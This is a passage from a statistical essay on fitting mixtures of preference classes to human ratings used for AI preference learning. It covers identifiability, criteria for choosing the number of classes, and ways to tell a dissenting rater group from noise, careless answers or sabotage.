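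The result also depends on the choice formula being right. If the 40% in the coin-tossing population chose the concise response 75% of the time instead of 67%, the total for that population would also be 50%. That could easily happen if the two detailed responses were so similar that they competed mainly with each other. More raters wouldn't fix this error, which is another reason to collect several linked answers per rater.

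Chidambaram and colleagues tested the advantage of three options on simulated raters with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each rater made one choice. They used EM-DPO, which fits a separate language model to each class, and measured how often the best-matching model predicted each personality's preferences:

| Accuracy (%) | Personality 1 | Its opposite | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
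| Ordinary DPO | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| Training with known personalities | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

The third option helped with the two opposites, as the theory predicts, but accuracy was still far below what was possible when the personalities were known. Some of the gain might have come from extra data, because a choice among three contains more information than a choice between two.

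A second experiment simulated users from four countries and linked 32 survey answers to each user. Average accuracy was 73.5% for EM-DPO, 73.0% for ordinary DPO and 74.0% when the countries were known. These figures are too close to show how much the linking helped.

### Which result applies

The theorems no longer conflict once their conditions stand side by side:

| Each rater supplies | Model | Do unlimited data determine the classes? | Source |
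|---|---|---|---|
| A ranking of the same m items | k Plackett–Luce classes, k ≥ (m+1)/2 | Not always | Zhao and colleagues |
| A ranking of the same m items | Two Plackett–Luce classes, m ≥ 4 | Yes | Zhao and colleagues |
| A ranking of the same m items | Up to ⌊(m−2)/2⌋! classes, m ≥ 6 | Yes, with exceptions of measure zero | Zhao and colleagues |
| One comparison | Two Bradley–Terry classes, shared pool of at least 5 items | Yes, with exceptions of measure zero | Zhang and colleagues |
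| One comparison | Linear rewards, any distribution of tastes | Not always | Chidambaram and colleagues |
| One choice among three | Linear rewards, any distribution of tastes | Yes, if the features vary enough and the other conditions hold | Chidambaram and colleagues |

AI preference data often fit none of these rows well, because most prompts come with their own pair of responses. If the scores for one prompt can't be used to predict the scores for another, each new prompt adds one pooled rate but two unknown score gaps, one for each class, so collecting more prompts increases the excess of unknowns over pooled rates. Saravanan and colleagues showed that anonymous labels on a single query can't even determine the amount of persistent disagreement.

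Shirali and colleagues prove that, without information about the annotators, no estimator that minimizes a sum of losses over comparisons can consistently estimate the variance of raters' reward gaps. For example, a pooled rate of 0.62 is compatible with a variance of zero, if every rater has a gap of 0.49, and with a variance of about 1.6, if the raters divide as on the panel.

A reward model gets around the shortage by assuming that the same features matter across prompts, so every comparison provides evidence about the same weights. But the theorem on linear rewards treats the features as known, whereas a language model learns them from the data. Chidambaram and colleagues leave more general reward models as an open question. An analyst can avoid relying on shared features by collecting comparisons of all ten pairs among five responses to one prompt, which meets the conditions of Zhang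 and colleagues' theorem for that prompt.

Identifiability also does not determine how much data the analyst needs. Suppose two opposite camps make up 51% and 49% of raters, and their score gaps are ln 4 in size. The pooled rate is then 50.6%, and it takes about 28,000 answers to put that rate two standard errors from an even split.

A practical check is to simulate answers from the fitted classes, with the same raters, items and number of answers as in the real data, and then refit the mixture from many starting points. If the new classes often look quite different from the ones that generated the answers, the analyst shouldn't interpret the original classes. She should also compare the best solutions for the real data, since very different classes with nearly equal likelihoods are a warning sign.

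### Lengthening rankings with generated responses

Li and colleagues (August 2026) try to solve the problem without asking raters for anything more. They start from the theorem that k classes need rankings of at least 2k items, and illustrate it with a synthetic test. Each response is a list of k integers, and class c ranks responses by the cth integer. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model on up to 100,000 rankings and measured how often it assigned new rankings to the correct class. With pairs, accuracy fell to about chance for three and four classes. More data didn't improve accuracy, but longer rankings did.

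Part of this failure was unavoidable because each pair has only two possible answers. Even an analyst who knows the classes can correctly identify raters from at most two of the k classes on any pair. With classes of equal size, that limits accuracy to 67% for three classes and 50% for four, and the limit is lower when classes agree about the pair. Longer rankings therefore make raters easier to classify even when the classes are known. The pairwise model scored well below these limits, so it also failed to learn the classes. The theorem doesn't explain why, because it concerns repeated rankings of one fixed set of items, whereas integer lists give all the rankings shared features.

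The MoPLEx method works as follows:

1. For each prompt, generate extra responses with the base language model.
2. Place them all below the responses that raters ranked, in no particular order.
3. Fit a Plackett–Luce mixture to the longer rankings with EM.

If the original responses have weights w_1 to w_m, from best to worst, and the generated ones have a total weight of Z, the probability of a lengthened ranking is the product, for t from 1 to m, of

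w_t / (w_t + … + w_m + Z).

Scoring many responses under every class takes a lot of computing resources. MoPLEx scores a few exactly and estimates the others with a linear approximation, which cut memory use by up to a factor of three. The approximation's average squared relative error was about 5% or less on models with up to 34 billion parameters.

Li and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. In UltraFeedback, the four "classes" are criteria such as honesty and helpfulness, and four responses are ranked on each. In Persona, the classes are 12 demographic profiles, and the data are pairwise comparisons. Clustering accuracy is the share of rankings assigned to the right class, and ranking accuracy is the share of pairs predicted correctly.

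| Accuracy (%) | Best baseline | MoPLEx |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, clustering | 27.2 | 70.9 |
| Persona, clustering | 19.6 | 57.1 |
| UltraFeedback, ranking | 63.3 | 75.0 |
| Persona, ranking | 57.7 | 76.4 |

The paper's headline gains of 43.7% and 15.2% are differences in percentage points. The first is the clustering gain on UltraFeedback, and the second matches the average ranking gain over the two datasets.

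These are large improvements, but the generated responses can't have made the classes identifiable. The responses depend only on the prompt, and the rule for placing them is the same for every rater, so two mixtures that produce the same original rankings also produce the same lengthened ones. Any extra information comes from the assumption that generated responses rank last, which is unrelated to how raters differ.

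The likelihood is higher when the generated responses have no influence. With original weights of 4 and 1, the formula gives the recorded order a probability of 0.8 if Z is 0 and 0.33 if Z is 1. A sufficiently flexible model can therefore improve its fit by pushing Z toward 0, which reduces the formula to the original comparison.

Li and colleagues offer a proof that k or more generated responses make the mixture identifiable, but the proof assumes data in which any response, including a generated one, may come first. In the data their method collects, the two original responses always come first. With 24 generated responses, the method therefore records only two of the 26 × 25 = 650 possible top-two orders.

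The proposition also fails as stated for three or more classes. It requires generated responses to have different scores within each class, but doesn't require classes to disagree about those scores. Suppose that all raters agree about the generated responses, and that these have the same total weight as the two originals. In one population, half the raters prefer the first original by odds of 7 to 3, and half prefer the second by the same odds. In another, about 76% of raters are indifferent between the originals, about 12% prefer the first by 9 to 1, and about 12% prefer the second by the same odds. Both populations produce top-two orders with the same frequencies, no matter how many generated responses there are.

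The assumption that generated responses rank last is only roughly true. Li and colleagues scored them with models trained on UltraFeedback, rather than collecting new human judgments, and found that over 81% fell below the existing responses and none reached the top two. But the method requires all of them to rank last. If each of ten generated responses independently had a 0.81 probability of falling below the existing ones, all ten would do so only 12% of the time.

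The experiments suggest that much of the gain came from something other than the generated responses. On UltraFeedback, MoPLEx reached a ranking accuracy of 70.7% without generated responses, 7.4 points above the best baseline. Adding the responses raised accuracy to 75.0%, a difference of about two standard errors over three runs. Li and colleagues made this comparison for ranking accuracy, but clustering accuracy would test their argument more directly.

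Longer rankings had a bigger effect on Persona, where ranking accuracy rose from 59.6% with 12 responses in total to 76.4% with 26. The generated responses may simply be useful training examples, since they teach every class's model to prefer the dataset's responses to the base model's own output.

Persona's clustering result needs a different explanation. If the 12 profiles were equally common and equally likely to see each comparison, a single binary answer could identify the correct profile at most 2/12, or 17%, of the time. The 57% accuracy probably means that the prompts or responses differed between profiles and revealed which profile was answering. Raters' own judgments of a few generated responses would provide evidence about the preferences that the method now assumes.

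## Choose the number of classes

Even when the data determine the classes, the analyst has to set the number of classes before running EM. The analyst can't choose it by likelihood alone, because a model with an extra class can match the smaller model by giving two classes the same scores, so it always fits at least as well. Analysts therefore use criteria that require an extra class to improve the fit by some minimum amount. These criteria often disagree, and most of them lead to too many classes if the model of each class is slightly wrong.

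### What each criterion rewards

Three common criteria add a penalty to the fitted model's deviance, which measures lack of fit. The analyst picks the number of classes with the lowest total.

- BIC adds p ln N, where p is the number of parameters and N is the number of raters.
- DIC, the deviance information criterion, adds 2p_D. Here p_D is the effective number of parameters, measured by how far the average deviance over the posterior distribution exceeds the deviance at its peak.
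- BPIC, the Bayesian predictive information criterion, is stricter and adds 3p_D.

For six items, an extra Plackett–Luce class adds six parameters: five score differences and a weight. With 1,000 raters, the class must lower the deviance by more than 41 to lower BIC, but only by about 12 to lower DIC and 18 to lower BPIC. Choosing by BIC therefore tends to give fewer classes, and the gap between its threshold and the other two grows with the number of raters. DIC estimates predictive accuracy, so choosing by it can add a class that improves predictions only slightly. Statisticians introduced BPIC partly because DIC tends to overfit.

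On the panel of 100 raters with ten answers each, two classes score best on all three criteria. A second class lowers the deviance by about 205, and a third wouldn't lower it further.

The analyst can compare models by held-out likelihood without counting parameters. She fits each model to some of the raters and calculates how probable it makes the other raters' answers. She should hold out whole raters, because single answers can't distinguish one class from two. On the panel, a typical rater's ten answers are roughly 2.8 times as probable under two classes as under one.

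These measures only compare models, so the best-scoring model may still fit badly. A posterior predictive check tests a single model. The analyst simulates many data sets from the model, using parameters drawn from the posterior distribution, and finds the share that deviate from the model's predictions at least as much as the real data do. This share, the posterior predictive p-value, should be near 0.5 if the model is right, and a very small value shows that the model fits the data badly.

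Mollica and Tardella check how often each item comes first and how often it beats each of the others. Their formula for the second check averages the classes' Plackett–Luce weights before computing the odds that one item beats another, which generally gives the wrong pair rates for a mixture with more than two items. The second check may therefore miss problems that the first one catches.

### Why the ordinary likelihood-ratio test fails

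A likelihood-ratio test can compare a model with K classes to one with K + 1. The test statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood, and textbooks compare it with a chi-squared distribution that has one degree of freedom per extra parameter. That comparison is valid only if, when the smaller model is true, the larger model's estimates settle around a single point inside the range of possible values.

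Mixtures violate this assumption in two ways. A class disappears if its weight is zero, which is at the edge of the weight's allowed range, and its scores then have no effect on the fit. A class also disappears if its scores match another class's, and then any split of the weight between the two fits equally well.

The usual 5% test is inaccurate even in the simplest case, where the extra class is a noise class and its weight is the only unknown. If no rater is actually careless, the best-fitting weight in large samples is zero about half the time, because a weight can't be negative. The test statistic is then zero too, so the test gives a false alarm only 2.5% of the time. If the class's scores are also unknown, EM can fit them to random variation, which raises the statistic, and the standard tables no longer apply.

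The bootstrap version replaces the tables with simulation:

1. Fit K and K + 1 classes to the real data and calculate the statistic.
2. Simulate, say, 99 data sets of the same size from the fitted K-class model.
3. Fit both models to each simulated data set and calculate the statistic again.
4. Count the simulated statistics that are at least as large as the real one, add one, and divide by 100. The result is the p-value.

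With fifty starting points per fit, the number Francis and colleagues used, step 3 takes 9,900 runs of EM. A small p-value shows that K exact Plackett–Luce (or Bradley–Terry) classes don't fit, which could mean that there is another group of raters or that the model of each class is wrong.

### How often the criteria find the right number

Mollica and Tardella tested the criteria on simulated data. They generated 100 samples for each true number of classes from one to four. Each sample had 1,000 rankings of six items, with classes of equal size. They then truncated some rankings, as voters do when they list only their favorites. Light truncation affected about 16% of the rankings and heavy truncation 70%. The table shows how often each method found the true number of classes. The nonparametric method allows any number of classes and estimates how many the raters form.

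| Correct (%) | BIC | DIC | BPIC | Nonparametric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light truncation, 1 class | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 classes | 97 | 96 | 98 | 91 |
| 3 classes | 93 | 91 | 94 | 88 |
| 4 classes | 66 | 81 | 77 | 50 |
| Heavy truncation, 1 class | 100 | 97 | 98 | 100 |
| 2 classes | 95 | 97 | 97 | 90 |
| 3 classes | 92 | 95 | 94 | 63 |
| 4 classes | 55 | 72 | 67 | 37 |

The criteria differ little up to three classes. With four, BIC selects the correct number much less often than DIC, and all its errors are undercounts. Under light truncation, it selected three classes in 30 of the 100 samples. Mollica and Tardella suggest that BIC's penalty is too severe for truncated data because a shortened ranking contains less information but still counts as a full observation in ln N.

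DIC's advantage depends on how the analyst estimates p_D. Another common estimate is half the variance of the deviance. With this estimate, DIC chose the correct number of classes in 67% of four-class samples under light truncation and 62% under heavy truncation, and it sometimes chose six or seven classes.

These conditions were favorable because the classes followed the Plackett–Luce model exactly, had equal weights and mostly had clearly different scores. The results therefore don't show how well any criterion would detect a 5% minority. With only six items, even unlimited rankings are not guaranteed to determine four classes, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

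### Three real data sets

In real data, nobody knows the right number, and the criteria can disagree widely:

| Data | BIC | DIC | Nonparametric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 435 car buyers | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 15,449 psychologists' ballots | 5 | 10 | 86 |
| The 5,738 complete ballots among them | 4 | 7 | – |
| 12,216 survey respondents | 7 | – | – |
| The same, with age and sex in the model | 6 | – | – |

The car buyers ranked six features, such as price, brand and exterior design. Mollica and Tardella's results imply that a second class lowers the deviance by 32.5. This is more than the DIC penalty for the extra class (12.9) but less than the BIC penalty (36.5), so DIC is lower with two classes and BIC is lower with one. The two-class model divides the buyers into 71% who care most about design and 29% who care most about price, although these shares are uncertain by about 10 percentage points.

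Two classes describe the data better than one, although BIC is only 4 points better for one class. The one-class model fails the predictive check on how often buyers put each feature first (p < 0.0001), while the two-class model passes it (p = 0.079). The one-class model does pass the check on pairs (p = 0.247), so an analyst who checked only pairs would have missed the problem.

The ballots come from the American Psychological Association's 1980 election, which had five candidates. DIC is lowest at ten classes, but it hardly changes from seven classes to twelve, and BPIC is only 3 points lower at ten than at seven. The ten-class model reproduces the overall first choices well (p = 0.471) but fails when Mollica and Tardella check ballots of different lengths separately (p < 0.0001). The model assumes that voters who list two candidates have the same mix of tastes as those who list three,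 but candidate C came first on 32% of two-name ballots and 20% of three-name ballots.

Fitting each ballot length separately gave 1, 2, 3 and 7 classes, 13 in all, and changed which candidates the classes put first. In the ten-class model, two classes with 16% of the voters put candidate B first. In the separate models no class did, and B had the fewest first places at every ballot length. Classes that put C first held 30% of the voters in the ten-class model and 56% in the separate models. The 56% overstates C's support because one-name ballots can identify only one class. C narrowly leads that class, so all 5,141 of its members count toward the 56%, although only 23% of them voted for C.

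The number of classes chosen also depends on the form assumed for each class. In *Angle-Based Models for Ranking Data*, Xu, Alvo and Yu (2018) analyzed the 5,738 complete ballots with a model in which a ranking is more probable the smaller its angle from a class's vector of scores. They tried up to five classes, and DIC was lowest at three, whereas the Plackett–Luce mixture for the same ballots had seven. Mollica and Tardella mention two older analyses of these ballots that found three groups, and one in which BIC was lowest at ten but nearly as low at four.

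Francis and colleagues analyzed the survey, a Eurobarometer study of science news, and wrote that without age and sex in the model, BIC kept falling as they added classes and showed no sign of a minimum. Their table contradicts this, because BIC falls to 9,674 at seven classes and rises to 9,693 at eight, where they stopped. The seventh class lowered the deviance by 85 and the eighth by only 25, while each added about 43 to the penalty. A later class could still bring BIC below 9,674, but the shrinking gains make that unlikely.

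With age and sex included, BIC reaches its minimum of 9,170 at six classes. This is about 500 points below the lowest value without them, so the two characteristics explain much that the classes alone could not. Francis and colleagues calculated the penalty from the number of cells in their table (5,760) instead of the number of respondents (12,216). Using the number of respondents would put the minima at the same numbers of classes.

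Different classes can have similar preferences. Four of the six, with three quarters of the respondents, rank television first and differ mainly in what they rank next. The survey also sampled clusters of nearby addresses, and Francis and colleagues expect some classes to reflect this design.

### How misfit creates classes

A criterion can also point to classes that don't exist. Suppose all the raters on a panel like brevity to varying degrees, and their chances of choosing the concise response are spread evenly between 0.7 and 0.9. Each rater answers ten questions. A single class with a rate of 0.8 predicts slightly too little variation between raters, so two classes, with rates near 0.74 and 0.86, raise the log-likelihood by about 0.009 per rater.

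With 100 raters, adding a second class lowers the deviance by about 1.8 but raises BIC's penalty by 9.2, so the analyst keeps one class. At around 750 raters, the drop in deviance and the added penalty are both about 13. In larger samples, two classes give the lower BIC, and the analyst would report two groups of raters even though tastes vary continuously.

*Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (Miller and Dunson, 2015) explains why more data make the problem worse. If an extra class brings the model even slightly closer to the true distribution, the total gain in log-likelihood grows in proportion to the number of observations, while a BIC-type penalty grows only with the logarithm. The gain therefore eventually exceeds the penalty, however small it is per observation. Held-out likelihood doesn't solve this, because the extra class does predict new raters slightly better.

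BIC avoids overcounting classes only if the model of each class is exactly right. *Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023) cites a proof that, in that case, BIC finds the right number as data accumulate. It also gives an example in which one of two well-separated groups doesn't have the assumed Gaussian distribution, and BIC already finds too many groups with 1,000 observations.

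*Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (Cai, Campbell and Broderick, 2020) proves a strong version of this for Bayesian mixtures. If no finite mixture of the assumed components matches the data's distribution exactly, but such mixtures can come as close as desired, then under mild further conditions the posterior probability of every finite number of components falls to zero as data accumulate. If the analyst sets a maximum number, the posterior typically concentrates on that maximum, so an estimate equal to the maximum is a warning sign.

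In one experiment, 99% of the data came from two Gaussian groups and 1% from a distribution of a different shape. The estimated number of components kept rising with the sample size. A latent-class analyst therefore can't ignore rare corruption, because even a small share of corrupted answers may produce extra classes as the sample grows.

A similar thing happened with real data on gene activity in mouse brain cells. With 100 cells, the estimate matched the known number of cell types, but it kept rising as Cai and colleagues increased the sample to about 3,000 cells. An analyst with only the full data set would have had no sign that a smaller sample gave a more accurate estimate.

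The theorem doesn't carry over exactly to rankings of a fixed set of items, because it requires mixtures with any number of components to be identifiable, and mixtures for these rankings aren't. The number of classes also can't grow forever. Six items have 720 possible rankings, so 720 classes, each devoted to one ranking, can match any distribution as closely as desired. But 720 classes are far more than anyone would want to interpret, and Miller and Dunson's argument applies until the fit is essentially perfect.

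### Tolerate a stated amount of misfit

Miller and Dunson's remedy, the coarsened posterior, assumes that the recorded data are a slightly distorted version of data that follow the model. In practice, the analyst raises the likelihood to the power α/(α + N), so the data count as Nα/(α + N) observations, which is always less than α. With N = 10,000 raters and α = 100, they count as about 99.

By the earlier arithmetic, if 10,000 raters' tastes vary continuously as above, splitting them into two classes gains only 1.8 after coarsening. That is too little to justify the false split against a BIC-type penalty of about 9. If the raters divide 70/30 like the panel, the second class gains about 200, which is enough to keep the real groups separate.

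Miller and Dunson tested a model that assumed Gaussian groups on data from two groups with skewed distributions. As the sample grew to 10,000, the standard posterior favored more and more groups, while the coarsened posterior with α = 100 still favored two.

The analyst has to choose α, which should be roughly the inverse of the misfit she expects per observation. A misfit of 0.009, for example, suggests an α of about 110. The choice can change the number of groups the model finds. When Miller and Dunson analyzed the speeds of 4,215 galaxies, values of α between 100 and 500 gave groups that matched the three or four visible in a plot, while larger values split these groups into smaller ones. Miller and Dunson leave estimating α from the data to future work and suggest comparing the results for several values.

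A single tolerance for the whole data set can fail if the model fits some classes much worse than others. On a rating panel, one group might follow the Plackett–Luce model closely while another gets tired and ranks its last few items carelessly. Li and Huggins (2024), in *Structurally Aware Robust Model Selection for Mixtures*, set a tolerance for each class instead. They assign every observation to a class, measure how far the members' data depart from that class's model, and choose the number of classes K that minimizes

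Σ_k N_k max(0, D_k − ρ) + λK,

where N_k is the size of class k, D_k is its misfit, ρ is the tolerated misfit, and λ is a small penalty per class. A class whose misfit is below ρ adds nothing to the sum, so splitting it only adds another λ.

Li and Huggins prove that, in large samples, this method finds the right number of classes if the model fits every true class to within ρ and fits clearly worse with too few classes. They compared three methods on 10,000 observations from two skewed groups, with equal and unequal skew. BIC found too many groups in both cases. The coarsened posterior found both groups when the skew was equal, but split the more skewed group when it wasn't. Their method found two groups in both cases. *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026) extends this approach beyond mixtures to other models with an unknown number of hidden components.

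These experiments used continuous measurements, so their results may not carry over to rankings or comparisons. The analyst also needs a defensible value for ρ, and Li and Huggins suggest choosing it with a small set of observations that experts have already sorted into groups. On a rating panel, that could be a few dozen raters who have explained their preferences in interviews. A tolerance can hide real groups as well as false ones. In the ten-answer example, a tolerance of 0.01 per rater would hide only a tiny minority with opposite tastes, but it could hide a much larger minority whose tastes differ mildly.

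Another approach gives less weight to observations that the model fits poorly. *Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* does this before calculating the criterion, and in its example the extra components disappear. This builds a kind of contamination model into the mixture, so an analyst who cares about minorities should check whose answers were given less weight.

An analyst can also fit many small components and merge those that belong to the same group. Cai and colleagues list several methods in which each class is itself a mixture, though nobody had worked out how the estimated number of classes behaves as the amount of data grows. She also needs a rule for deciding which components belong together. In the Eurobarometer survey, she could merge the four television classes if she only wants to know each group's main source of science news, but she should keep them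 apart if she is choosing between radio and newspapers as a second outlet.

Whichever method she uses, the analyst can refit the model to random subsets of, say, a quarter and a half of her raters, and plot the number of classes selected against the number of raters. If the number of classes levels off, misfit is less of a concern. If it keeps rising, she should check how each new class's preferences differ from those of the existing classes. A class that prefers different items may be a small group of raters that the smaller samples couldn't reveal. A class that only holds an existing class's preferences more strongly or more weakly is probably a product of misfit.

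## Test a dissenting class against corruption

An extra class can improve a model's fit even if its members have no preferences in common. On the panel of 100 raters with ten answers each, adding a noise class to a single preference class lowers the deviance by more than 100, although no rater answers at random. The fit improves because random answering describes the thirty dissenters poorly, but better than the majority's scores do.

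*Consumer Reactions to E. Coli and Antibiotic Residue Recalls* added a class with all its weights at zero to a model of shoppers' choices, found that this improved the fit significantly, and classified 31% of respondents as answering at random. Some of them may instead have had unusual tastes, since the random class was the only alternative to the main one. The analyst should therefore also fit a model that gives dissenters their own scores.

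### A noise class or a class with its own scores

A detail-lover on the panel chooses the detailed response 80% of the time, and a coin-tosser chooses it 50% of the time. Each of the detail-lover's answers therefore provides, on average,

0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.193 nats

of evidence against coin-tossing, where a nat is one unit of natural-log likelihood. Thirty raters with ten answers each supply 300 answers. The deviance counts log-likelihood twice, so giving the thirty their own scores lowers it by 2 × 300 × 0.193, or about 116. Ten responses have nine score differences, which a noise class doesn't have to estimate, so BIC adds a penalty of 9 ln 100, or about 41. The gain is much larger than the penalty, and the analyst accepts the class.

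If each rater answers only two questions, the gain is about 23, which is too small to justify the class under BIC, even though the thirty raters like detail as much as before. Fitting nine scores adds about nine points to either gain by chance, but this doesn't change the BIC result in either case.

This calculation overstates the mixture's advantage because it treats each rater's class as known. In practice, both models have to infer it, and the noise-class model can improve its fit by assigning some majority raters to the noise class. With ten answers per rater, the average gain falls from 116 to about 87, which still exceeds the penalty. With two answers per rater, it falls from 23 to about 1.3.

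The second drop is so large because coin-tossing can imitate the panel almost perfectly when raters give only two answers. The best-fitting model of this kind supposes that 28% of raters always choose the concise response and 72% toss coins:

| Concise choices out of two | Actual panel | Best noise-class model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46% | 46% |
| 1 | 32% | 36% |
| 0 | 22% | 18% |

It would take about 6,100 raters like these for BIC to favor the model that includes the dissenters' scores, but about forty are enough if each gives ten answers. An analyst with a fixed budget should therefore buy more answers per rater before recruiting more raters.

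Choice modelers, who study how people choose among products, journeys or treatments, have made the same comparison on real data. They often assume that some respondents ignore a feature such as price, and model them as a class whose weight on that feature is zero. One study concluded from such a model that 90% of respondents ignored cost. Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013), in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, suspected that these classes also include people who care a little. In three case studies, they estimated the weight instead of fixing it at zero. The fit improved each time, and for most features neither class had a weight of zero. They warn that, conversely, a class with a small estimated weight may include a few people who really do ignore the feature.

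Leaving out the noise class can also mislead, because careless answers may then look like a dissenting minority. Jonker (2024) shows this in *Fitting garbage class mixed logit models in Stata*, where 750 people from a commercial survey panel each made 13 choices between two medical tests that differed in speed, convenience and reliability. A model in which everyone's tastes follow a normal distribution implies that 14% of people prefer a slower test and 14% a less reliable one, which is hard to believe. After Jonker added a noise class, these shares fell to 3% and 5% of the remaining respondents.

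But the estimated size of the noise class depended on the prior he chose. The class held 34% of respondents when he gave each person a 50% prior chance of belonging to it, and 28% when he lowered that chance to 20%. The 95% credible intervals, 33–36% and 26–29%, don't overlap, so neither accounts for uncertainty about the prior. The prior would probably matter more with fewer than 13 answers per person.

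The analyst should fit three models, one that adds only a noise class, one that adds only a second preference class, and one that adds both. If twenty of the panel's dissenters prefer detail and ten choose at random, only the third model describes them correctly. She can also replace BIC with the bootstrap from the previous section, using the noise-class model to simulate the panels.

### Predict the dissenters' next answers

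A second set of scores should also predict answers that the analyst didn't use to estimate it. She can fit both models to some of each rater's answers and predict the rest. Hess and van Cranenburgh (2025), in *Flexibility without foresight*, give the formula:

P(next choice) = Σ_k z_rk P_k(next choice),

where z_rk is the posterior probability that rater r belongs to class k, and P_k is that class's choice probability. For a rater who chose the concise response twice in ten comparisons, the model with two preference classes predicts that she will choose it next time with probability 0.2. The noise-class model predicts 0.5.

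If the thirty dissenters each answer five more questions, they will choose the detailed response about 120 times out of 150 if they are detail-lovers, and about 75 times, with a standard deviation of 6, if they are coin-tossers. The test needs new answers because chance alone makes some coin-tossers look like detail-lovers. Among 100 coin-tossers, five or six would choose the concise response at most twice in ten comparisons, but their next answers would split about evenly.

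This test works only if the held-out answers come from raters whose other answers the analyst has seen. For a new rater, z_rk equals the class weight, and the models predict similar chances of choosing the concise response, 62% with two preference classes and 69% with the refitted noise class. An answer from a new rater therefore separates the models by only about 0.01 nats, roughly a twentieth of the separation from a known dissenter's answer.

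Hess and van Cranenburgh found this pattern in 400 people's travel choices and 2,147 people's choices among COVID-19 vaccines. They held out all the choices of a fifth of the people and the last choice of everyone else. Models with latent classes or continuously varying tastes fitted the data much better than models without either, but predicted new people's choices no better. When the predictions used the remaining people's earlier choices, these models predicted those people's last choices substantially better than the simpler models did.

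Hess and van Cranenburgh scored each model by the average probability it gave to the option people chose. An analyst should average the logarithm of that probability instead, because averaging the probability itself rewards overconfidence. If a rater chooses the more detailed response 80% of the time, the correct forecast of 80% scores 0.68 on average (0.8² + 0.2²), but a forecast of 100% scores 0.8. This scoring method may have affected Hess and van Cranenburgh's ranking of the models, but not their argument about raters whose class is unknown.

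Like a repeat test, successful prediction rules out coin-tossing but not sabotage.

### Look for the class among new raters

The organizers can recruit a second panel and look for the same class there. The analyst should keep the class's scores from the first panel and estimate only the share of the second panel that belongs to it, so that she doesn't fit new scores to noise in the new data. If that share is clearly above zero and the old scores predict the new dissenters' answers, the class extends beyond the original thirty people.

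The shares don't have to match closely. Even if every rater's class were known, the difference between two panels of 100 would have a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so shares of 30% and 20% would not be surprising.

Raters who answer at random may also appear in similar numbers on both panels, but if the analyst fits unconstrained scores to them each time, the two sets of estimates will be unrelated. Raters who always choose the left option will probably reappear too, since that habit isn't specific to one panel. A coordinated group will reappear only if it can join again, so the organizers should recruit the second panel through a different vendor or by direct invitation.

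If the class doesn't reappear, the cause is less clear. The first thirty may have been a coordinated group, or the first vendor may have recruited many engineers who sincerely like detail. Before dismissing the class, the organizers should check whether the second panel included the same kinds of people.

### Compare the class with rater characteristics

If a class reflects a shared taste, its members may have other things in common, such as an occupation or a native language. The analyst should test characteristics that she left out of the model. If she used age to set the class weights, age affected who was assigned to the class, so an association between age and class partly results from her modeling choice. Francis and colleagues ran this kind of check when they compared the Eurobarometer classes with respondents' countries, and they also found differences by urbanization.

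Such an association is weak evidence of taste, because carelessness also varies with personal characteristics. *Exploring the importance of controlling heteroskedasticity and heterogeneity in health valuation*, a study of how Dutch respondents value states of health, placed 29% of them in a noise class. If we read its coefficients as odds ratios, as their values suggest, women had about half men's odds of being in that class. Compared with people aged 36 to 54, those aged 16 to 35 had 2.4 times the odds, and those over 55 had about a fifth. An analyst who found the same associations in a dissenting class could easily mistake carelessness among young men for a difference in taste.

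It helps to predict the direction of the dissent in advance. If the organizers expect technical staff to prefer detail and then find that the detail class consists mostly of technical staff, carelessness is a poor explanation. However, the panel can reveal only large differences. If half the raters are technical staff, and 40% of them but 20% of the others like detail, the difference is just over two standard errors. The analyst could easily miss a smaller difference, and one who tries twenty unrelated characteristics should expect about one association at the 5% level by chance. Finding no association is weak evidence against a shared taste, because people who like detail may differ from the rest in ways that nobody recorded.

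The same characteristic can also suggest both taste and carelessness. *Do people have differing motivations for participating in a stated-preference study?* asked people which kinds of research study they would rather join and found two classes that differed in age, education and the prevalence of diabetes. The smaller class, with 24% of participants, cared strongly about payment. That is a coherent preference, but people who take part mainly for money may also put less effort into their answers.

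### Check for nuisance rules

A dissenter may be following a simple rule unrelated to response quality, such as "choose the left response" or "choose the longer response." The analyst can add a class for each rule, with a single parameter for how reliably its members follow it.

If the organizers randomize which side each response appears on, a rater who always picks the left one seems to choose at random until the analyst includes display order, which explains all her answers. If the detailed response always appears on the left, she seems to consistently prefer detail, and no reanalysis can distinguish her from a rater who does.

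Length is harder to test because the panel's detailed responses are presumably also the longer ones. A rule that picks the longer response 80% of the time then fits the thirty raters' choices as well as their own scores do. The rule uses one parameter instead of nine, which lowers the BIC penalty by 37 points, while the eight extra scores improve the fit by only about eight points by chance. BIC will therefore favor the length rule even if all thirty raters read the responses in full and prefer the longer ones for their content.

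To distinguish raters who like detail from raters who follow the length rule, the organizers need pairs in which the longer response isn't the more detailed one, such as a padded, repetitive answer against a shorter one with more information. Raters who like detail should prefer the shorter answer, and raters who follow the rule should prefer the longer one. If both kinds follow their preference 80% of the time, a rater who likes detail is 4³, or 64, times as likely as one who follows the rule to pick the more informative response in four of five such pairs. The organizers can also pair a long, plainly wrong answer with a short, correct one. A taste for detail is unlikely to explain choosing the long answer there, but following the rule or sabotaging the panel could.

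The analyst can also remove suspicious raters and check whether the class remains. *Patterns of SARS-CoV-2 Testing Preferences in a National Cohort* found five classes among 4,793 people who chose between ways of getting tested. The study refitted the model four times, leaving out combinations of the 392 people who kept choosing the same position and the fastest 5% or 10% of respondents. Estimates for the smallest class varied, but class sizes and the importance of each feature stayed much the same. The classes therefore didn't depend on the most obviously careless respondents, though these filters would miss people who answered carelessly at a normal speed and varied their choices.

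Evidence from outside the comparisons is especially valuable, because the model hasn't already used it. *Did a bot eat your homework?* looked for bad actors in an online survey of patients' preferences. It checked ten comprehension questions, completion times, unvarying answers, inconsistent reports and implausibly long lists of medical conditions in the screening questions. If the panel's dissenters fail such checks much more often than the majority, the analyst should suspect carelessness or fraud, even if the dissenters' answers fit a second set of scores.

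### The same order, followed less consistently

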